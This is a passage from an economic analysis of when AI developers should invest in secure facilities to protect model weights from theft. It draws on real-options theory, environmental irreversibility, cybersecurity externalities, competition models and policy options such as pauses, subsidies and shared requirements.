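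Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the effects of a temporary change last after conditions return to normal. Dixit found significant hysteresis even when sunk costs are small. In the plant example, cutting the opening cost by nine tenths would still leave the gap between the two prices at a little under half its original width. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to more general patterns of change and finds that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow.

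For an AI developer, this means that a rise in the threat large enough to justify making a new building secure may not justify moving out of an ordinary one already in use. Likewise, a developer that has moved into an SL5 facility may sensibly stay there after the threat has eased, because moving out and back again would be expensive.

Hysteresis comes from the future costs of switching, whereas in the sunk cost fallacy people continue with a plan because of what they have already spent on it. A manager who refuses to leave a site because "we've just spent a billion dollars on it" could be making either argument. One way to tell is to imagine the company had received the site as a gift. The manager is right to stay if staying would still be cheaper, but if the gift would change the manager's mind, the argument was only about the money already spent.

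A developer can avoid much of the switching cost by deciding when it was going to build or replace a data centre anyway. AI companies add computing capacity quickly, so they probably get this chance more often than a steelmaker. However, each ordinary site a developer adds also raises the cost of moving later.

### When the harm can't be undone

So far the irreversible step has been spending money. The opposite argument applies when the damage is irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, traces that argument to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. They showed that when development would permanently damage the environment, the chance to learn more is a reason to protect it for now.

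Suppose that a resort in an unspoilt valley would be worth 100. The valley in its natural state will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, and the answer will be known next year. Its expected value is 90, so a simple comparison favours the resort. But if the owners leave the valley alone for a year, they can keep it if it is worth 140 and build the resort if it is worth 40. Ignoring the resort income they lose in the meantime, that plan is worth

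0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 100 = 120.

The extra 20 is an option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The owners have it only while the valley is intact. Other economists have used the two terms differently.

The arithmetic is the same as for the widget factory, where the firm also gained by delaying an irreversible step. For the developer, however, the irreversible event is a theft, and doing nothing makes a theft more likely. While only the developer has the weights, it can learn more about the model before deciding whether to sell access, publish the weights or delete them. After a theft, it can no longer keep a dangerous model out of other hands. The chance to learn is therefore also a reason to protect the model.

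### Sunk spending against lasting damage

Waiting to invest reduces the risk of wasting money but increases the risk of a theft, and both losses are hard to undo. Environmental economists have studied the same conflict in climate policy, where society can waste money on equipment for cutting emissions or be left with greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the two pressures together. According to Pindyck, Kolstad used a two-period model in which society learns more about the damage before the second period. Either pressure can be stronger, depending on how fast the gases disappear compared with how fast the equipment wears out, and on how much benefit society expects from cutting emissions.

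Kolstad also simulated climate policy over 20 ten-year periods, with society gradually learning whether warming was a big or small problem. Only the sunk cost of equipment made a difference, so learning was a reason to do less in the near term. Warming was slow enough that society could always make up for a late start by cutting emissions a little further. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, he found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could preserve flexibility. A developer can do something similar by limiting access to its weights for now, since it can easily lift those limits later.

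Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how harmful a pollutant must be before society should pay to stop emitting it. In his example, society can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does a certain amount of harm every year it remains in the environment, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. The interest rate is 4 percent and the volatility of the harm is 20 percent.

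Under the NPV rule, society should act when the harm reaches $16 per ton a year. Allowing for the option to wait doubles the threshold to $32. If the pollutant never disappeared, the same formula would give a threshold of about $21. Permanent damage makes early action more attractive, but in this example it doesn't remove the reason to wait.

Pindyck explains that acting commits society to the whole cost at once, while waiting a little longer only allows a little more pollution. Similarly, building a secure facility commits a developer to its whole cost, while delaying construction by a month adds only a month of exposure, which may be a small risk if a theft in any given month is unlikely. But a single theft can cause most of the damage, whereas one month's emissions add only a little to a large stock.

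The possibility of catastrophe can reverse the result. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, modelled a disaster that permanently reduces welfare to zero. They found that lasting pollution had a stronger effect than sunk equipment, so society should cut emissions more now. The difference was larger when the cuts also made the disaster less likely. But Pindyck reports that in 2003 the same two economists found the reverse, using a two-period model with figures from a well-known climate model.

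Earlier work by Clarke and Reed, which Pindyck also describes, suggests that how much people should pollute depends on how pollution affects the risk of catastrophe. If a disaster is equally likely however much people pollute, they should pollute more now, because they may not be around to benefit from restraint. If the risk rises steeply with pollution, they should pollute less. If it rises slowly, either could be right.

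These differing results don't give a general rule, and Pindyck knew of none. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr also found no simple effect when uncertainty is small. In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) describe two thresholds, one environmental and one economic, that guide policy when both kinds of irreversibility are present. For a developer, the equivalents might be the capability at which a stolen model could do lasting harm and the level of expected harm that would justify the cost of a facility.

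The climate studies identify what the developer needs to find out. Kolstad's simulation favoured delay because society could make up for a late start by doing more later. That reason doesn't apply to a developer, who can't make up for a theft by guarding the original more carefully afterwards. Protection is also worth more if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which it may not do if attackers could soon get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. The remaining question is how long the damage from a theft would last.

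### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model, but the thief's advantage may be short-lived. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anybody can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persisted, a state that stole a leading model would have a few months before anybody could download an equivalent.

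Suppose that a theft does harm at a rate of H a year to begin with, and that the harm then fades at a constant rate δ. With an interest rate of r, its total present value is

H / (r + δ).

At an interest rate of 4 percent, harm that never fades has a present value of 25H, where H is the initial annual harm. If the harm halves every four months, the decay rate δ is about 2.08 and the present value is only about 0.47H. The developer would need to expect 53 times as much initial annual harm to justify the same spending on protection. The building would also outlast the damage by decades, which favours waiting under Kolstad's analysis.

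A small amount of lasting harm changes this result completely. Narain and Fisher cite an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. Suppose that 15 percent of the harm from a stolen model is permanent in the same way and the rest halves every four months. The total is then

0.85 × 0.47H + 0.15 × 25H = 4.15H,

which is almost nine times as much as if all of it faded. Nine tenths of the total comes from the permanent part. So a developer should worry less about how fast most of the advantage fades than about whether any of it lasts.

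Some of the harm from a theft could last because the thief used the model before others caught up. A state could use a few months' exclusive access to break into networks and leave hidden ways back in, or to find out how to make a weapon. Those results would remain useful after the model was out of date.

The thief could also use the model to speed up its own AI research. If the model doubled the thief's pace, much as METR estimated for Anthropic, the thief would do eight months' work in four. Even if everyone else then got an equally good model, the thief would keep its four-month gain. The thief would need enough chips to use the model on that scale, so this matters more for a leading state than for a criminal gang.

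Research know-how may stay valuable longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that losing it could erode a company's technological lead and make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. They also point out that a thief can learn some of it from a few lines of code or a short conversation. An intruder who breaks into a developer's network to copy weights may well take some of this know-how too, and could use it to build models long after the stolen one is obsolete.

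### When others stop catching up

The four-month estimate describes the gap in May 2026, but a developer deciding on a facility that opens in 2029 needs an estimate for that year. The gap could be longer by then if open-model companies stop releasing their best models, or if the leading developers keep their strongest models for internal use. A thief who took an unreleased model would start further ahead than a comparison of released models suggests.

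Weak security may be one reason the gap between leading developers and their rivals is short. AI Frontiers reports OpenAI's suggestion that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, on one of OpenAI's models. If leading developers protect their models and research better, their rivals may take longer to catch up, and a successful theft would then be worth more to the thief. So a developer can't use today's gap alone to decide how much protection it will need after its security has improved.

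The protection may also be incomplete once customers can use the model. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. A developer that plans to sell access soon after training should therefore count only the harm that the facility itself would prevent. The facility offers more benefit if the developer keeps the model for internal research, because customers then have no access through which to extract information.

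Finally, the fading calculation assumes a single theft. An attacker who stays inside the network can copy each new model as the developer finishes it. If that happens every few months, the advantage never fades much, and the harm is close to that of one permanent loss for as long as the access lasts. Pindyck's pollutant likewise remains a problem as long as somebody keeps emitting it, even if it decays quickly. A secure facility that opened after the first theft could still prevent the theft of later models, though it couldn't recover the first one.

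## Competition, losses borne by others, and the choice to pause

If a foreign state steals a developer's best model, the developer loses part of its lead, but other people may suffer most of the harm. Thieves might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers or design a weapon, and the victims would probably have no way to make the developer pay. Yet the developer pays for the whole secure facility that would help prevent the theft. So even a developer that forecasts well and calculates correctly may start building it later than everyone else would want.

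The rule from the worked example gives the length of this delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each unprotected year causes an expected loss of 60 to the developer and 240 to other people. The facility costs 100, none of which the developer can recover, and waiting adds one unprotected year. If the developer counts only its own losses, it should build now only if the chance of needing the facility is above 62.5 percent, but this threshold falls to 25 percent if it counts everyone's losses. If the estimated chance were 25 percent today and rose by ten percentage points a year, a developer counting only its own losses would start almost four years too late for society.

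### Losses that fall on other people

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a company that catches a computer virus and passes it to its business partners. If the partners could trace the virus and recover their costs, the company would have to treat those costs as its own. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (2016) examines how far the legal system already makes companies bear such losses. Harm from a stolen model would be much harder to trace, and could exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

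Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added external losses to the Gordon-Loeb model to find out how much a company should spend from society's point of view. If a successful attack costs the company ℓ and other people X, the best spending z maximises

[v − S(z, v)]p(ℓ + X) − z.

The company leaves out X. Where the 37 percent ceiling applies, including X raises it by 37 percent of the expected external loss. (*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that the ceiling doesn't always hold.)

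The company in Callegaro and colleagues' example expected to lose $390,000 a year and should have spent about $52,000 to protect itself. If other people would lose three times as much as the company from the same attacks, the best spending for society is about $115,000. Security and breaches together would then cost the company and others a total of about $240,000 a year, compared with about $302,000 if the company spent only $52,000.

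Companies don't seem to make this adjustment. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no thought to externalities when deciding what to spend. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the result potentially rational underinvestment, meaning that a company can spend too little for society while correctly judging its own interests.

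Some companies also spend too little on protecting themselves. In a 2013 Accenture study that Gordon and colleagues cite, 45 percent of chief information officers admitted to underinvesting. Better information might help those companies, but it gives them no reason to care about other people's losses.

Nevo thinks AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but bear only a fraction of the potential harm. In his example, a foreign state hides a way into an AI system and saves it for a war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the flaw.

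The gap between private and social benefits may be smaller when only one developer improves its security. A state that wants any leading model will probably go after the easiest one to steal. If one developer reaches SL5 while a rival with an equally good model stays at SL3, the state can steal the rival's model instead, so society may gain very little even though the first developer has protected its own business.

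### Sharing information about threats

In 2015, Gordon and colleagues argued that companies would delay security spending less if they told each other about attacks. In their example of the security consultants, sharing also raised the chance that the company would hire the consultants from 50 to 57.5 percent, because the company sometimes acted on a false alarm. This is more than the company should spend for its own benefit, but they point out that it would probably bring spending closer to what society needs. If the shared information were perfectly accurate, the company would be no more likely to hire the consultants than without sharing, but it would hire them sooner.

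The method should suit AI developers in some respects. Gordon and colleagues expect the signal to be most accurate among similar companies, and there are only a few leading developers, all of them similar. One developer may detect a serious attempt by a state only once every few years, but five developers that pool their experience will have about five times as many cases to learn from.

Each developer would also like to receive the others' information without sharing its own, and may be especially reluctant to tell its closest competitors about a successful theft. The executives interviewed thought sharing could be very valuable but wanted some protection from legal liability first.

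In the survey, however, information sharing was among the government incentives that did little to motivate companies to spend more. That counts against the prediction that sharing raises spending, but it is weaker evidence on timing, since sharing could lead a company to invest earlier without investing more.

Shared information could even lengthen the wait if it included news that a better defence was coming. Waiting for better controls can make sense for society as well as for the developer, though not in the example above. When everyone's losses count, building now costs 100 and waiting costs 0.3 × (100 + 300) = 120. Suppose there is an even chance that, when the developer gets its answer in year 1, it can buy equally good protection for 40 instead of 100. The expected cost of waiting falls to 111, and it would fall only to 102 if the cheaper protection were certain to appear, so building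 now is still better.

The prospect of better controls therefore matters less when a year of exposure is very harmful. The calculation also favours waiting by assuming that the new protection would take no longer to install. Nevo expects attackers to take up new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate their use. If he is right, attacks could improve before defences do during a year's wait.

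### When competition shortens the wait

In the standard real options model, one firm has the exclusive right to invest and can wait as long as it likes. A firm with rivals may lose the market to one of them while it waits. Grenadier (2002) found that competition drastically reduces the value of the option to wait.

Lead times change how rivals respond to each other. *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) models two firms that sell the same product and don't yet know how strong demand will be. Each can invest early or wait until it knows. Investing lowers a firm's production costs, so a firm that invests early can produce more and push its rival to produce less.

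With moderately expensive capital and no uncertainty, their formulas give the following profits in arbitrary units:

| | Rival invests early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests early | 110 | 117 |
| Firm waits | 107 | 115 |

Each firm earns more by investing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest early and earn 110 each, although they would have earned 115 each if both had waited.

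Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive because a firm that waits can match its investment to actual demand. The next table uses the same capital costs and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of demand divided by the gap between the highest price any customer is expected to pay and the cost of production before any investment.

| Uncertainty | Investment is instant | Investment takes time |
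|---|---|---|
| Below 27% | Both invest early | Both invest early |
| 27% to 34% | One invests early, one waits | Both invest early |
| 34% to 40% | Both wait | Both invest early or both wait |
| Above 40% | Both wait | Both wait |

When investment takes time, a firm can see whether its rival has started before deciding how large to make its own project. If the rival waits, the firm builds a larger one. Waiting is therefore more dangerous for the rival than it would be if the firm had already fixed its plans. Firms invest early mainly to avoid falling behind, which Dewit and Leahy call a defensive motive.

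In the bulk chemical industry, for example, a typical titanium dioxide plant opened at least four years after the decision to build it. Kerr-McGee introduced investment plans before its rival Du Pont had finished expanding, which forced Du Pont to revise its plans.

Competition can speed up an AI developer's spending on ordinary data centres in the same way, since more computing power helps it win customers. A secure facility does much less to help the developer compete, and operating one slows its research. Dewit and Leahy's result would apply to security if being secure won business. Stein-Perlman allows for one such case, in which the US government prefers to work with the most secure company.

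### When competition lengthens the wait

In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman argued that a company that adopted SL5 alone would become less competitive, mainly because its development would slow. He thought this was why companies weren't planning to adopt it, and that strong security would require them to coordinate. Nevo makes much the same argument about heavy spending on security, but neither measures how much less competitive a developer would become.

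Suppose operating at SL5 would save a developer an expected loss of its own of 60 a year. The resulting slowdown costs it 80 a year if it acts alone, including 60 in business lost to faster rivals, but only 20 if every developer operates at SL5. Acting alone, the developer loses 20 a year overall, so it wouldn't activate the facility even if the building were free. If its rivals also operate at SL5, it gains 40 a year.

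The developer has to count all of the 80 as a cost, but a government shouldn't count all of it as a cost to society, because most of it is a gain for somebody else. This competitive cost begins only when the developer activates the facility, but it can also stop construction, because a developer that never expects to activate a facility has no reason to build one.

Competition also gives a developer a reason to want better security. Stein-Perlman argued that if thieves can immediately take an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer can't give safety much priority without being overtaken. Good security preserves the lead that would allow the developer to be careful. Whether the developer loses more ground through theft or through research slowed by security depends on the size of the slowdown and the chance that a state would succeed in stealing the AI, and nobody has measured either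 well.

Rivals may also wait because the first to act pays more. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two firms that can enter a new market. The second to enter has lower costs because it learns from the first firm's mistakes. Each firm hopes the other will go first, so both wait too long.

Suppose that going first costs 100 and following costs 80. Once both firms are in the market, each earns 9 a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm that holds back gives up 9 − 5 = 4 a year, but saves 20 if its rival moves first. If neither firm has agreed to lead, each enters at a rate of

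4 / (100 − 80) = 0.2 a year,

and the first entry comes after two and a half years on average. If following cost only 60, the average wait would be five years.

Those firms want to enter a market, but developers that need a new kind of chip could get stuck in the same way. The first developer might have to persuade the chip maker, guarantee an order and discover the flaws in the design. Its rivals could then buy a tested chip without doing any of this. A developer that would gladly be second may wait a long time if all the others would too.

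### Holding the model back until protection is ready

In the worked example, halting a dangerous model at a cost of 100 a year made waiting cheaper than building now, but the gap lasted only one year. With a 30 percent chance of needing the facility, a halt is a cheaper answer than early construction only if the gap is shorter than about two years and four months. If the developer waited for the model to arrive before starting a three-year build, the expected cost would be

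0.3 × (100 + 3 × 100) = 120,

compared with 100 for building now.

The developer also has to go through with the halt. Suppose the gap is one year and exposure would cost everyone 300. Waiting is then better for society than building now if the chance that the developer halts is more than one in three. But halting would cost the developer 100, while exposure would cost it only 60, so it wouldn't halt if it followed its own interests.

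Recent news reports give some evidence of what developers do when stopping is expensive. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model where that work didn't meet strengthened controls. OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the company's Critical level. According to Axios, OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer.

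Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's earlier policy, as quoted in AI Lab Watch, already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's similar exception required it to confirm rigorously what the competitor had done, announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. But every developer could apply Anthropic's reasoning to the others, and all of them could end up with weak safeguards.

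OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can stop valuable work when it fails a security requirement, and it is better evidence of this than a written promise. It is weak evidence about whether the developer would stop for years. If a pause costs 100 a year, two weeks cost about 4 and three years cost 300. A company can give its staff and computers other work for two weeks and probably keep its customers, but over three years it could lose its place in the industry.

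A long pause by one developer may also stop protecting people before it ends. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a developer that holds back its leading model for a year could see others release an equivalent well before the year is over.

Anthropic's change is more relevant to a pause lasting years. Under the new condition, the company doesn't have to pause when it has no significant lead, which is when a long pause would hurt it most. It might still choose to stop in a real emergency, despite the policy. But a developer shouldn't plan on a three-year halt just because a competitor managed two weeks. Short pauses are more useful for measures that take weeks, such as removing stray copies of the weights or restricting who can access them.

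### Subsidies, shared facilities and common requirements

A subsidy reduces U, the part of the cost that the developer can't recover. In the example, a developer that counts only its own expected loss of 60 should build now if the subsidy is at least 74 and it could claim the same amount later. If the offer expires this year, 52 is enough, because waiting would mean losing the subsidy. Building now would save society 20 on average compared with waiting. Most of the subsidy moves the cost of the facility from the developer to taxpayers.

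The developer may not need a public subsidy to prepare in stages. If the first stage saves a year and the developer expects to activate the facility, preparing in stages would cost it 40.5, compared with 48 for waiting. A subsidy would make more difference at the larger commitments that follow.

In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives were the most likely to lead companies to spend more on security. This isn't surprising, since all three give companies money. Faster security clearances had little effect, although an AI developer that has to vet a large team might value them more than most companies would.

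The case against subsidies is that a government could pay a developer for work it would have done anyway, or for a building it never activates. The developer also knows more than the government about its costs and plans, and has a reason to exaggerate what it needs. The government could hold back part of the money until a trial showed that the developer could activate the facility on time, but operating the facility would still put the developer at a competitive disadvantage.

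A shared facility divides the building cost and removes the penalty for going first. Nevo proposed government-owned sites that companies would help run, much as they do at US national laboratories. A shared building is also more likely to be used. If each of five developers had an independent 30 percent chance of needing it, the chance that at least one would need it would be 83 percent. But faster AI progress would affect all five, so their needs would be closely related and the true figure is probably well below that.

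Because of the same connection, several developers might need protection in the same month, and a facility built for one model would then leave the others exposed. A shared site would put several valuable models in one place, where a single intruder might reach more than one. Competitors would have to trust the operator with their secrets, and the government would have to decide whose model to admit first.

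Common requirements could change the decision more than subsidies or shared facilities, because they lower the cost of operating. In the earlier example, activation cost a developer 80 a year if it acted alone but only 20 if every developer did the same. A rule binding all the leading developers would turn an annual loss of 20 into a gain of 40. It would also make it harder for a state to turn to a less protected rival.

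Each developer would still need to know that the others were complying. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company can't simply choose to show how secure it is, so its competitors may reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Nevo wanted American intelligence and military agencies to attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly exercises. Those tests could provide some proof, but developers in other countries probably wouldn't submit to them.

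Gordon and colleagues showed that a badly chosen requirement makes a company less secure if its budget is fixed and it was already dividing the money well. In a simple version of their model, a company spends 4 on each of two defences and has a 4 percent chance of a breach. If a rule makes it spend 6 on the first, it has only 2 left for the second, and the chance rises to about 4.8 percent. If the company can increase its budget, it chooses to spend about 3.2 on the second defence, and the chance falls to about 3.4 percent.

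Standards can also take years to write, while threats change within weeks. Several technical questions about SL5 are still open, so an early rule might force every developer to build the same unsuitable facility. A fixed construction deadline would also remove the option to wait if the forecast improved. A government could avoid some of that waste by requiring the slow preparations now and tying activation to a capability threshold. Developers would then lose less by complying, provided the threshold applied to all of them and somebody could tell when a model had crossed it.
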